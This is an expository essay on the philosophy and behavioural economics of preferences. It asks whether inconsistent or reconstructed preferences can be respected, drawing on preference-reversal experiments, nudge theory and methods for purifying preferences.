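# Are There Real Preferences to Respect When a Person's Preferences Are Inconsistent or Reconstructed by Others?

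## What does it mean to respect a person's preferences, and why might there be none?

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, such as tea over coffee or surgery over waiting. Hosts, doctors, employers and governments often make decisions for other people, and common moral advice is that they should go by what those people prefer. They can follow this advice only if those people have a preference, which can be doubted in two kinds of case. In the first, a person's ranking of two options reverses when the choice is put in a different form. In the second, a person cannot speak for herself, so others have to reconstruct what she would want. Some conclude that in these cases there is no actual preference to respect, and that anyone who tries to respect one is deferring to somebody's idea of the person.

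Suppose a guest at a dessert counter takes whichever dessert is at the front, fruit or cake, and is content either way. His host now wants to bring the dessert he prefers to his table. She has watched him choose many times, but that doesn't help, and neither does asking, because he picks whichever dessert she names first. She could bring both plates and let him choose, but she would have to put one of them nearer to him.

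### What a preference is

On one view, a preference is a kind of judgement. In *Preferences, Decision Theory, and Consequentialism*, the philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman (2011) calls it a "total subjective comparative evaluation". It is an evaluation because it is a view about which option is better. It is comparative because it ranks one option against another, which a want does not do. It is subjective because the ranking is the person's own and depends on how she sees the options. It is total because it takes in everything she regards as relevant to the choice. Hausman insists on "total" because economists explain what people choose by their preferences, beliefs and constraints, so nothing else may compete with preferences in settling the choice.

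People use "prefer" more loosely in everyday speech than Hausman does. A diner might enjoy steak more than salad but order salad for the sake of the animals. In Hausman's sense she prefers to order salad, though she might well tell her friends that she prefers steak. The philosopher Kalle Grill, in *Respect for what?*, asks what somebody else should order for her, and thinks it may depend on whether that person is acting as her proxy or treating her to dinner. So "serve what the guest prefers" can be ambiguous even when the guest's preferences are consistent.

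The rival view is that a preference is a disposition to choose, which is different from the choice itself. Guala illustrates the difference in *Preferences*. Tony likes Pizza Vesuvio better than Pizza Bella Napoli, but goes to Bella Napoli because he believes Vesuvio is closed tonight. Vincent goes to Bella Napoli because he likes it better. They make the same choice from opposite preferences. Guala therefore takes preferences to be dispositions that depend on beliefs, and he leaves open what produces them, which may differ between a person and a committee. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, oppose the tradition in economics that treats preferences as a way of redescribing behaviour, and defend the view that they are real phenomena, as electrons are in physics. The dispute is still open, and *What Preferences Really Are* (2022) contains an argument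 that economics can do without an explicit definition of preference.

Whether the guest has a preference can depend on how we define the word. If preferences are dispositions, he clearly has one, because he is disposed to take the dessert at the front, but he isn't disposed to take cake over fruit regardless of where they are placed. If preferences are judgements of value, it is less clear that he has one, since he may reach for the nearest plate without having judged either dessert to be better.

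### When preferences are consistent and complete

Economists usually require preferences to meet some formal conditions. One is transitivity, which means that someone who prefers cake to fruit and fruit to cheese must also prefer cake to cheese. If she prefers cheese to cake instead, then whichever of the three she gets, she would rather have had one of the others.

Context-independence means that a ranking does not shift with irrelevant features of the situation, such as the order of dishes on a counter. The guest seems to violate it, but it is not always obvious which features are irrelevant. Oliver (2024), in *On choice inconsistency*, points out that a dessert may seem fresher at the front, which a customer may value. The economist Michael Bacharach's work raises a more radical doubt, which Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) apply to the same counter in *Preference purification and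 the inner rational agent*. A customer may see the choice as one between "the cake at the front" and "the apple at the back". When the plates are moved, he sees new options, so he does not contradict himself by choosing differently. His choices are inconsistent only to a theorist who regards the cake as the same thing in both places.

Completeness requires that a person rank every pair of options, ties included. Sarah Raskoff, drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang, describes someone torn between oatmeal and pancakes. Each is better in some respects, and the person has no settled rate for trading those respects against each other. This is a gap in the ranking rather than a tie, because any small improvement to the pancakes would break a tie, but this person would remain as torn as before. Infante and colleagues note that Hausman thinks the logic of comparison demands transitivity but denies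 that sound reasoning must always produce a complete ranking.

### The argument

Hausman and Welch, quoted by Infante and colleagues, define autonomy as "the control an individual has over his or her evaluations and choices". On a common view, respecting a person's autonomy means giving effect to what the person prefers. Valdman (2007) argues in *Respecting Persons, Respecting Preferences* that helping someone satisfy her autonomous preferences is part of respecting her as a person, and that the state has a defeasible obligation to do so. For Grill, respecting a preference means taking oneself to have some reason to satisfy it. He distinguishes this from care, which is concern for how well the person's life goes.

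Grill also explains why the difficulty stayed out of sight for so long. Liberal writers have typically assumed that people are well informed, that their preferences are steady and fit together, and that they choose accordingly. If all of that holds, then a person's choice, her preference and her will come to the same thing, and nobody needs to ask which of them deserves respect. Without it, the following argument becomes available:

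1. To respect a person's autonomy is to honour her preferences.
2. In many matters her preferences shift with the way the choice is put, or she forms them only in the act of choosing or answering. (Where she cannot speak, she can't supply them at all.)
3. So anyone who wants to honour her preferences must first settle on a description of them, by deciding which of her conflicting choices to count or by filling in what she left open.
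4. That description is a proxy model: other people, or machines, have built it, and they use it in place of her own say.
5. So respecting her autonomy comes down to honouring somebody's model of her.

The opening premise is stronger than anything Valdman or Grill holds. Valdman treats respecting preferences as only part of respecting a person, and means only autonomous preferences. Grill thinks that choices also deserve respect in their own right, so if a colleague takes one of two identical hummus wraps, swapping it for the other is disrespectful even if she was indifferent between them. Other accounts of autonomy do not rest on preferences, and someone who holds one of them can reject the opening premise.

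Describing a person's preferences can involve a model, as in a proposal by the health economists Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker that Infante and colleagues discuss. A physician must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. She has the patient's answers to an earlier survey about risky treatments, but the answers are inconsistent under the standard theory of rational choice. Under the proposal, she would use the answers to estimate how much known biases affected the patient's choices, correct for those biases, and choose the treatment using the corrected model's ranking, which the patient never gave.

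Two different claims can support the conclusion that there are no real preferences to respect. The weaker claim, the evidence version, is that others only ever have access to a model of the person's preferences. The stronger claim, the existence version, is that there is no determinate preference for the model to match.

If the evidence version is right, the guest has real preferences and the host may be mistaken about them. She should therefore look for more evidence, prefer arrangements he can undo, and take his word over her theory when he gives it. But it doesn't follow that she is honouring only her model of him. People rely on some picture of even their most consistent friends to learn what they want, so if relying on a picture meant honouring only the picture, nobody would ever have honoured anyone's preferences.

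The existence version would support more. If there is no fact about whether the guest prefers cake or fruit, the host's model can't be accurate or inaccurate on that point. She is making a decision and can't claim to have discovered his preference. Her reasons have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from his health or from his having told her to choose. But if respect means honouring preferences, and he has none in this matter, then nothing she does here counts as respecting him. The conclusion that respect is honouring the model requires a further assumption, that a model can substitute for a preference that doesn't exist, and the numbered premises do not contain it.

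Writers move easily between the versions. Oliver's argument that a third party who sees someone choose inconsistently cannot tell which choice was the error is about evidence. He adds that perhaps neither choice reflects the person's values well, or perhaps both do, which is closer to a claim about what there is to know. Infante and colleagues argue more directly for the existence version. They imagine Joe, a customer who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is displayed in front, and a second being who shares Joe's feelings but has unlimited information, attention, intelligence and self-control. If the relative value of cake and fruit is still undetermined for this being, he can take whichever is in front without making any error in reasoning. In that case, correcting Joe's mistakes would not uncover a hidden ranking.

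### The cafeteria

The best-known published form of the argument is in Sunstein and Thaler (2003), *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*. Libertarian paternalism is their name for steering people towards choices that are good for them while leaving them free to choose otherwise. In their example, a cafeteria director notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She has to put the food in some order. She could choose the order she thinks would leave customers best off, pick one at random, try to make customers as obese as possible, or give them what she thinks they would choose on their own.

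Opponents of paternalism would tell the director to give customers what they would choose on their own. Sunstein and Thaler answer that this is much harder than it sounds, because if the arrangement significantly affects what customers select, then their true preferences "do not formally exist". The director has to choose some arrangement, and whichever she chooses will affect what people take. She cannot match it to preferences that did not exist before it. Since nobody would recommend a random or harmful arrangement, she is left with the one she thinks best for the customers. Choosing on that ground is paternalism as Sunstein and Thaler define it, an attempt to influence people's choices in a way that will make them better off.

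Sunstein and Thaler extend the reasoning to retirement savings. In one study they cite, initial enrolment in company pension plans rose from 49 to 86 per cent when employers enrolled staff automatically. As with the cafeteria director, they argue that an employer cannot stay neutral by doing what most employees would want, because across a range of savings rates it is "meaningless" to ask what that is. They concede that the range has limits, since no framing is likely to get people to save 99 per cent of their income. They also argue that forcing everyone to choose does not solve the problem, since some people would rather not have to.

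Both halves of this reasoning have gaps. A display effect does not by itself show that people lack preferences, as Sunstein and Thaler's own example illustrates. When a change in tax law let employees pay for parking out of pre-tax income, Sunstein and Thaler's university made that the default. The two assume that every employee preferred to pay less tax, but suspect that many, probably including themselves, would never have returned a form to get the benefit. So a default can change behaviour a great deal without changing the preference. A large effect on a group is also weak evidence about any one member. If the two groups of employees in the pension study were alike, and nobody joins only when joining takes effort, then about half would have enrolled under either rule and about one in seven under neither. The default would have decided enrolment only for the other 37 per cent, so any missing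 preferences would be theirs.

The director cannot avoid influencing what people choose, but paternalism, as Sunstein and Thaler define it, also requires a certain aim. A director who tosses a coin is not being paternalistic, and neither is one who puts the cake in front because it has a shorter shelf life, a case Oliver takes up from Sugden. These policies may be worse, but they are available, so the cafeteria case can show at most that paternalism is the best option. *Libertarian Paternalism* (2016) recounts that the legal scholar Mitchell denied that paternalism is inevitable in his 2005 reply, "Libertarian Paternalism Is an Oxymoron".

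In their later book *Nudge*, Sunstein and Thaler say that the aim is to make choosers better off as judged by themselves. Infante and colleagues object that the director can use this standard only if customers have an underlying preference that does not vary with the display. But Sunstein and Thaler's claim that paternalism is unavoidable relied on customers having no such preference. The usual answer is that the director can reconstruct what customers would choose if they made no mistakes, which needs a separate argument.

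On autonomy, Sunstein and Thaler accept only part of the numbered argument. They say that appeals to autonomy lose force when people's choices result from how their options happen to be arranged. But they think it is respectful enough to leave people free to refuse what the planner has arranged, and they do not conclude that respect is owed to the planner's model.

### Four conditions that look alike

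"No well-formed preference" can describe at least four conditions. The host needs to know which one she is dealing with, because they call for different responses.

The guest's preferences may be inconsistent, if he really does rank the cake higher when it stands in front and the fruit higher when the fruit does. Then he has more preferences than she can satisfy, which is a different problem from his having none. She needs a reason to count one preference over the other, or some way to weigh them. Grill suggests weighing them by intensity, measured by what the person would give up. Someone who would pay $5 to eat his cake and $7 to keep it has a net preference of $2 for keeping it. This method works only if the amounts are stable, and in one well-known experiment the median price people put on a coffee mug more than doubled depending on the framing.

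Or the guest's preferences may be incomplete, meaning he has never ranked the two desserts, even as equal. The existence version needs this condition. It also holds, before the choice is made, for many constructed preferences, which a person forms while choosing. Whichever dessert the host brings, she goes against no ranking of his, so he has no complaint on that point. But she has no basis for choosing between the desserts, and observing him further won't give her one.

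Preferences can also be definite at each date and still change over time. A worker may want to spend at 25 and wish at 65 that she had saved. Oliver argues against automatically siding with the regret, because the older self may have forgotten what the younger one wanted just as easily as the younger one failed to foresee what the older one would want. The worker has a preference at both ages, and the difficulty is deciding which should have authority.

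Finally, a preference may exist without others knowing about it. A patient may have decided years ago whether she wanted life support, told no one, and now be unconscious. Her doctors lack evidence of her preference, but that is no reason to conclude that she had none.

A guest who ranks two desserts equally can behave exactly like one who has no ranking, so the two cases are hard to tell apart from the outside. The host could test for a tie by adding a spoonful of cream to the dessert at the back. If the desserts tie for the guest and position only breaks the tie, he should now choose the one with cream. If he keeps taking the front one no matter which dessert has the cream, they were not tied. He may have no ranking, he may care where a dessert stands, or he may never have looked far enough along the counter to see the cream.

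## How inconsistent and unstable are people's preferences?

The guest at the dessert counter is fictional, so he doesn't show how common such people are. Psychologists have looked for them mainly by offering gambles. A simple gamble consists only of chances and sums of money, so an experimenter can change how she asks about it and be fairly sure she has changed nothing else.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

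Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had people choose between two bets and later put a price on each bet separately. One participant, a male college student, faced these two, with a roulette wheel to settle them:

- Bet A gave him 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points and otherwise cost him 150.
- Bet B gave him 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points and otherwise cost him 100.

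Bets A and B are worth almost the same, paying on average about 385 and 386 points. The student chose B all three times, but he settled on a lowest selling price of 550 points for A and 400 for B.

Suppose that a single ranking lies behind these answers. His price for A then means that playing A and having 550 points are equally good in his eyes, and his price for B means the same of B and 400 points. He would obviously rather have 550 points than 400. If ~ stands for "ranks equal with" and > for "ranks above", his answers come to this:

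A ~ 550 points > 400 points ~ B > A

The chain starts and ends with A, so a ranking that matched it would have to place A above itself, which is impossible whatever the student's attitude toward risk.

In the interview afterwards, according to Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript, Lichtenstein showed him that his answers could lose him points. He agreed that he would pay 550 points for A, swap A for B, and sell B back for 401. He would then hold neither bet, as at the start, but be 149 points poorer, and she could repeat the trades for as long as he stuck to his answers. Economists call this a money pump. He conceded that his answers were inconsistent, but he couldn't find one he was willing to give up. He said that cutting his price for A to 399 would only make him "look rational", because he wouldn't really sell it for that, and that he wouldn't be happier playing A. He also said that he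 would have asked more for B, but 400 was the most it could pay. Perhaps he thought of a price as a fact about the bet rather than a measure of how much he wanted to play it.

He was not unusual. In the first of the three experiments, 173 male undergraduates chose between bets and named selling prices for them, all hypothetically. In the six pairs of bets that Lichtenstein and Slovic analysed, 127 of the students (73 per cent) showed the expected reversal every time they could. Whenever they had chosen the safer bet, they later asked more for the riskier one.

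Students chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher in 42.5 per cent of cases, and did the opposite in only 3.1 per cent. Carelessness would not produce this pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to fit a model in which each student has one true ranking and sometimes slips, but its best fit required the two kinds of reversal to be equally common. The students' own ratings also suggest that they weren't just breaking ties. They rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and when they had chosen the safer bet, the average was 3.10 if they went on to reverse and 3.06 if they did not.

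Lichtenstein and Slovic had predicted the reversals from a theory about how people price bets and choose between them. Someone pricing an attractive bet starts from the amount she could win and adjusts downwards for the risk, usually by too little. Someone choosing between bets has no such starting point and gives more weight to the chances of winning. One participant said the riskier bet's worth to him changed "because it wasn't being compared with something".

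Economists had reason to hope that the effect was an artefact. David Grether and Charles Plott's *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) describes its experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". According to Slovic's *The Construction of Preference*, Grether and Plott worked from a list of thirteen criticisms and possible flaws, including that participants might have behaved oddly because psychologists ran the earlier studies. They added real incentives, let people declare themselves indifferent, and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals persisted. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* had also reported them among gamblers at a Las Vegas casino. For one pair of bets there, 87 per cent of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the other.

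These people's preferences may not really run in a circle, because the chain above assumes that a person's price for a bet is the sum she would trade it for in a direct choice. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested that assumption in 1990 by adding a third option, a sum of money between a person's two prices. For the student, it might have been 475 points. If his prices match what he would choose, he should take A over 475 points and 475 points over B. Since he also takes B over A, his choices would be circular. If he takes the 475 points over A, then he priced A too high, and his choices may be consistent.

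Only 10 per cent of the reversals in that study were circular. In the other 90 per cent, the person's choices were consistent with one another but not with her prices. Nearly two-thirds of all the reversals came from overpricing the riskier bet. So most people who reverse rank the options in the study consistently when we only ask them to choose. Slovic warns against treating that ranking as the true one, because "overpriced" only means priced higher than the person's choices imply. Still, a mismatch between choices and prices is a smaller problem than the student's chain suggests.

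### Choices that go in a circle

Intransitive choices would be worse, because people's answers would conflict even when every question was asked the same way. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tried to produce such choices with five gambles, each of which paid a prize or nothing. The first offered 7 chances in 24 of winning $5.00. Each later gamble had one more chance in 24 of winning and a prize 25 cents smaller, down to 11 chances in 24 of winning $4.00. Participants saw the chances only as slices of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to pay.

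Tversky expected some people to ignore these small differences in the odds when choosing between neighbouring gambles and take the bigger prize. But he expected them to notice the larger difference between the first gamble and the last, and take the safer one. His first participant followed this pattern, choosing each gamble over the next one down in 75 to 85 per cent of trials, but the first over the last in only 15 per cent.

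Tversky had screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who seemed most likely to behave in this way. Six of the eight made circular choices by his measure, and the result was statistically significant for five. Because of this selection, the experiment shows only that circular choice is possible under conditions designed to produce it, and Tversky claimed no more than that. The pattern was also less common when the options were further apart. Among 36 new students, 13 showed it with the original gambles, but only six did when Tversky doubled the steps in probability. When he explained transitivity to the participants in the main experiment, they were almost certain that their own preferences satisfied it.

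In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue that choices that form a cycle don't establish that a person's preferences are inconsistent. They imagine a professor who meets a student at one of three places. Given any two of them, she chooses the one nearer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. Over a term she picks the alumni centre over the library two-thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two-thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two-thirds of the time. These totals form a cycle, even though she ranks the three places consistently on each day.

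A stricter test allows for this. Suppose that someone takes x over y on 90 per cent of occasions and y over z on 90 per cent. Then on at least 80 per cent of occasions she must rank x over y and y over z at once, and if each day's ranking is transitive, she must take x over z at least that often. In general, where P(x,y) is the proportion of times she takes x over y, any mixture of transitive rankings must satisfy

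P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1.

The professor's figures come to exactly 1. Regenwetter and his co-authors applied the test to Tversky's data and to more than 20 other studies, and found violations about as often as chance would produce them. *Risky decision making* calls the older evidence for intransitivity inconclusive, since transitive models can also explain it.

A good fit to their model undermines the inference from variable choices to circular preferences. It doesn't prove that a person has a full ranking on every trial, because the model assumes this.

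Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, offer newer evidence on the other side. They designed lotteries that can lead people to choose in a circle. Suppose lottery A pays $2, $4 or $9, B pays $1, $6 or $8, and C pays $3, $5 or $7, with each sum equally likely. A has a five-in-nine chance of paying more than B, and the same is true of B against C and C against A. Picking the lottery more likely to pay more seems sensible for any one pair, but anyone who always does so will choose A over B, B over C and C over A. With lotteries of this kind, Butler and Pogrebna found that cycles could be the most common pattern, even after they had considered explanations that combine transitive preferences with chance. So some circular preferences are probably real, but it takes careful design to find them.

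### Mugs, snacks, digits and faces

Similar effects appear with things other than gambles, which might have been a special case because few people have settled views about them. In one problem that Slovic describes, 67 per cent of people chose the road safety programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4 per cent would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. People seem to favour whatever they regard as most important when they choose, but to trade it off against the rest when they fill in a number.

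In 1990 Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave coffee mugs to some students and asked what price they would sell them for. Other students, the choosers, had no mug and said for each of several prices whether they would rather have a mug or the money. Both groups were deciding whether to go home with a mug or with cash, but the median value was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. Economists call this the endowment effect. If chance decided who got a mug, the two groups should have liked mugs about equally, so owning one for a few minutes seems to have made the difference. The experiment compared different people, so it doesn't show any one person contradicting herself.

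Preferences can depend on timing as well as ownership. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen reported in 1998 that office workers choosing a snack for the following week often picked fruit, but many switched to something less healthy when the snack arrived. People who were hungry when they chose in advance also leaned towards the less healthy snacks. Someone who switched may have had one definite preference when choosing and another a week later, like the worker who spends at 25 and regrets it at 65.

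In a study published in 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked business students whether they would buy various goods for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, students whose digits were in the top fifth offered about $56 on average, and those in the bottom fifth about $16. These irrelevant digits affected how much students would pay but not how they ranked similar goods, since nearly all offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for the better of two wines.

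Later studies suggest that the original figures are a poor guide to the usual size of this effect. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found little anchoring for common goods and lotteries. In 2014, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated another of the 2003 experiments, about payment for listening to unpleasant noises, and found a much weaker effect that was not statistically significant. A 2021 meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides still found a moderate effect on average, but an argument that depends on people's valuations being arbitrary shouldn't rest on the original keyboard result.

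People often fail to notice when they are given an option they rejected, an effect called choice blindness. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to hand them the rejected photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Some explained their choice by a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The same group later got similar results with jam and tea in a supermarket.

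This experiment gives us reason to doubt that we can learn what people prefer by asking for their reasons. It is mainly evidence about how long preferences last, and weaker evidence about whether people had them when they chose. A person can find one face more attractive, forget that moments later, and then make up a reason for a choice she wrongly believes was hers.

### Built or found?

Slovic explains such results by arguing that people often construct their preferences while answering, using whatever the question brings to mind. They may start from a number and adjust it, rely on the most important feature, or ignore what the options have in common. He quotes an old joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks the evidence best fits the third umpire. According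 to Simon et al. (2008), researchers in this field commonly say that preferences are more like the product of architecture than of archaeology, meaning that people build them more than they uncover them.

People sometimes repeat the claim without its limits. Slovic applies it to options that are "important, complex, and perhaps unfamiliar", and his examples include jobs, homes and surgical treatments as well as gambles. He doesn't say that people construct a routine preference, such as tea over coffee, each time they choose. A constructed preference also need not be arbitrary, since a person can construct one by thinking hard about which of two jobs she wants.

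In 1996 Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which differs from the view his experiments with Grether seemed to support. He argued that people have consistent preferences but must discover them through practice, feedback and incentives to take care. In his account, people answer unfamiliar questions impulsively at first, and the anomalies come from experiments that stop at those first answers.

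Some of the evidence supports him. In 2005 Plott and Kathryn Zeiler ran the mug experiment again with training, paid practice rounds and anonymous answers, and the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices disappeared. At a sports memorabilia market, List gave people one of two collectables of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. If owning a thing made no difference, about half should have accepted. Professional dealers came close to that, while ordinary collectors mostly kept what they had. Collectors with more trading experience were more willing to swap.

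Reversals between choosing and pricing can shrink too. According to Slovic, two teams finally eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. One team was Grether and James Cox, who reported their results in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1996). Collins and James (2015) say only that Cox and Grether reduced how often reversals occurred.

It is less clear that anyone in these studies discovered a preference. A market that penalises inconsistency gives people a reason to become consistent whether or not they had a preference to discover. Lichtenstein and Slovic pressed 11 of their participants in interviews. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after seeing the money pump, and two refused to change anything. The nine who changed made their answers consistent, but they could have done so by altering either the choice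 or a price, and consistency doesn't show which alteration was right. In 2011 Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden used Plott and Zeiler's procedure and found no gap for mugs but a persistent one for lotteries, so the mug result doesn't carry over to everything.

A better test would be to train people in different ways, with different starting prices, and compare the rankings they reach. If training helps people discover preferences they already have, the same person should reach roughly the same ranking by any reasonable route, but if training only builds a ranking, the result should depend on where she started. Consistency alone can't settle the question, because the valuations of Ariely's students kept a sensible order at whatever level the digits had set. The two views may also be right about different goods. Someone who has drunk from mugs all her life has experience to draw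 on when she prices one, but she may have nothing comparable for an 11 in 36 chance of 1,600 points.

### How far the instability reaches

Other work also suggests that some preferences are more stable than others. In *Towards a Liberal Behavioural Political Economy*, Dold and Lewis (2024) discuss the economist Shaun Hargreaves Heap, who doubts that there is always a correct preference for policy to support. They note that he limits this claim to an important subset of decisions and accepts that people sometimes have stable preferences that don't depend on context. In *Constructive Alignment*, a paper on how AI systems shape what people want, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review work from several fields and find that values and long-term commitments persist more than momentary wants. They add that making a choice changes people's preferences mostly when those preferences were already weak or uncertain.

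Preferences are only relatively persistent, and even preferences about important matters can be unstable. Kanwal and Tran also cite the finding that people view a medical treatment more favorably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, though the odds are the same. A patient facing surgery for the first time is making an important choice she knows little about, and Slovic expects people to construct their preferences in such cases. Having lived with a preference, or choosing between options that are far apart, seems to keep it stable more than high stakes do.

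Grether and Plott drew a much more sweeping conclusion, that reversals suggest "no optimization principles of any sort lie behind even the simplest of human choices". If they were right, people would have no ranking for anyone to respect, even in easy cases. But the reversals count against this, because the student's answers would have had nothing to conflict with if he had no preferences at all. To show that the answers were inconsistent, Lichtenstein had to assume that the student would rather have 550 points than 400, and the money pump embarrassed him only because he minded losing 149.

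A high rate of reversal in an experiment doesn't show what share of a person's preferences is unstable, because researchers may select cases where they expect inconsistency, which is a good way to study how people decide. Lichtenstein and Slovic matched their bets so that neither was better value, and gave them features that they expected would lead people to choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. Tversky selected both his gambles and his participants to make cycles likely. If the student had been choosing between Bet B and a bet with the same odds and half the prize, he would very probably have preferred Bet B however he was asked. Whether he has a preference therefore depends on the pair of options, and even if he has none between A and B, he would still have many others for someone else to respect.

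## Can true preferences be recovered by correcting a person's mistakes?

One way to respect a person's inconsistent preferences could be to treat the inconsistency as a mistake and work out what the person would have chosen without it. Hausman calls this preference purification. It aims to remove errors of reasoning, attention, information and self-control, leaving a latent preference, which is a ranking that supposedly lies behind the person's choices even when those choices fail to express it.

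True preferences are sometimes easy to recover. Infante and colleagues reject purification in general but accept it for energy tariffs. In some retail markets, competing suppliers sell the same energy at different prices, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest tariff when the tariffs are complicated. A customer on a more expensive tariff has presumably made a mistake. An adviser who points her to a cheaper one isn't replacing her preferences with his own, because she would rather pay less for the same thing.

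The adviser can be confident because we can rank the tariffs by price, whatever the customer thinks of them. We have no similar standard for ranking fruit against cake. If a student values a mug at $7 when selling it and $3 when choosing between it and money, one of the figures may be a mistake, but we can't tell from the difference alone whether $7 is too high or $3 is too low.

### How purification works

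The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel describe a choice by the objects on offer and the "ancillary conditions". These are features of the situation that may affect what a person chooses, but that the planner treats as irrelevant to the person's welfare. At a dessert counter, the desserts are the objects and their order is an ancillary condition. One dessert ranks above another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. If C(A, d) stands for the desserts he is willing to choose from menu A under display d, then

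x ranks above y if and only if y is never in C(A, d) when A contains both x and y.

Suppose the counter can offer cake, fruit and rice pudding. In one display the order from the front is cake, pudding, fruit, and in the other it is fruit, pudding, cake. The host watches her guest choose from every combination:

| On offer | Cake nearest the front | Fruit nearest the front |
|---|---|---|
| Cake and fruit | Cake | Fruit |
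| Cake and pudding | Cake | Cake |
| Fruit and pudding | Fruit | Fruit |
| All three | Cake | Fruit |

The guest never takes pudding when he could have cake, even if the pudding is nearer, so cake ranks above pudding. Fruit ranks above pudding for the same reason. But he takes cake over fruit in one display and fruit over cake in the other, so that pair stays unranked. The host has learned only that he shouldn't bring pudding. Bernheim and Rangel, as quoted by Infante and colleagues, tell the planner "to live with whatever ambiguity remains".

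A ranking of this kind can't run in a circle, even if the person's choices between pairs do. Suppose A ranked above B, B above C, and C above A. Offered all three, the person would have to take one, and would always be passing over an option that ranked above it. The definition rules that out, so at least one of the three rankings can't hold.

The method is cautious, since a single choice of pudding over cake would leave that pair unranked too. Bernheim concedes that it may leave many options unranked when a person's choices are often inconsistent, according to Fumagalli's *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025).

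Bernheim and Rangel suggest filling some of the gaps by discarding "suspect" choices, which people make when something impairs their attention, understanding or ability to carry out a decision. If a pillar hid the fruit whenever the cake stood in front, the host could ignore the middle column of the table, and fruit would then rank above cake. In later work Bernheim counts a choice as a mistake only if the person misunderstood the options, despite having the information to understand them, and would otherwise have chosen differently. By this definition, a guest who passed over the fruit because he misread its label made a mistake, but a guest who read both labels correctly and took whatever was in front did not.

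Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein assume that people have underlying preferences that don't depend on the situation. They describe a choice problem as a pair (A, f), where A is the set of options and f is the frame, such as the order of the plates. The frame triggers a rule of thumb, which together with the person's underlying preferences determines his choice. A planner who knows the rule can infer the person's preferences from his choices, then pick the frame in which he will choose what he prefers.

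A simple model shows how this could rank the cake and the fruit. Suppose that standing in front adds the same number of cents, b, to what either dessert is worth to the guest. When the cake is in front, he takes it unless the host offers him more than 30 cents to take the fruit. When the fruit is in front, she has to offer more than 50 cents to get him to take the cake. So at the points where he would switch,

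cake + b = fruit + 30

fruit + b = cake + 50.

Adding the two equations gives b = 40, so the fruit is worth 10 cents more to him than the cake. Bernheim and Rangel's method left this preference undetermined. But the result depends on the model's assumption that position helps both desserts equally. If being in front adds 20 cents to the cake's value and 60 to the fruit's, he would make the same choices while valuing the cake 10 cents more than the fruit, so the host can't tell from these choices which model is right.

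Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker developed their method for professionals, such as the physician whose unconscious patient gave inconsistent answers to a survey. They think rational choices under risk should follow expected utility theory, in which a treatment's value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. To describe how people really choose, they use cumulative prospect theory, in which people weight probabilities unevenly and give losses more weight than gains. The physician fits prospect theory to the patient's answers. She keeps the resulting outcome values, but replaces the patient's probability weights with the real probabilities and removes the extra weight on losses.

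Correcting a patient's answers can make a large difference. Suppose the patient said that living with her condition would be as good as having an operation with a 90 per cent chance of full health and a 10 per cent chance of death. If full health counts as 1 and death as 0, expected utility theory puts the value of living with the condition at 0.9. But suppose her other answers suggest that she treats a 90 per cent chance as if it were 70 per cent. Leaving aside any extra weight on losses, the corrected value is then 0.7. An operation with an 80 per cent chance of success now looks better than living with the condition, so the physician should operate. Yet the patient's answer implied that she would refuse any operation with less than a 90 per cent chance of success.

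Bleichrodt and his co-authors would rather interview patients and ask them to reconsider inconsistent answers, but an unconscious patient can't do this. They admit that some of their assumptions, including "the very existence of true underlying preferences", are controversial, and defend the method as the best available when someone has to make a decision using poor data.

### The inner rational agent

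Infante and colleagues argue that purification depends on an implausible picture of the mind. A planner who uses latent preferences to choose between displays needs preferences that don't change with the display, or the best display would still depend on which one was used. They must also be the person's own judgements, since planners like Sunstein and Thaler's cafeteria director claim to make people better off as judged by themselves. A customer's ranking of energy tariffs is consistent because it follows the prices. Nothing comparable determines how someone ranks cake and fruit, so any consistency has to come from the person's own thinking. Purification therefore assumes that everyone has some way of reasoning that would rank the options consistently if nothing interfered.

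Infante and colleagues call the imagined reasoner the inner rational agent. In this picture, ordinary human psychology is a shell around the agent. Poor attention keeps information from reaching the agent, and weak self-control stops the agent from carrying out its decisions. The planner tries to look past the shell and find out what the agent wants.

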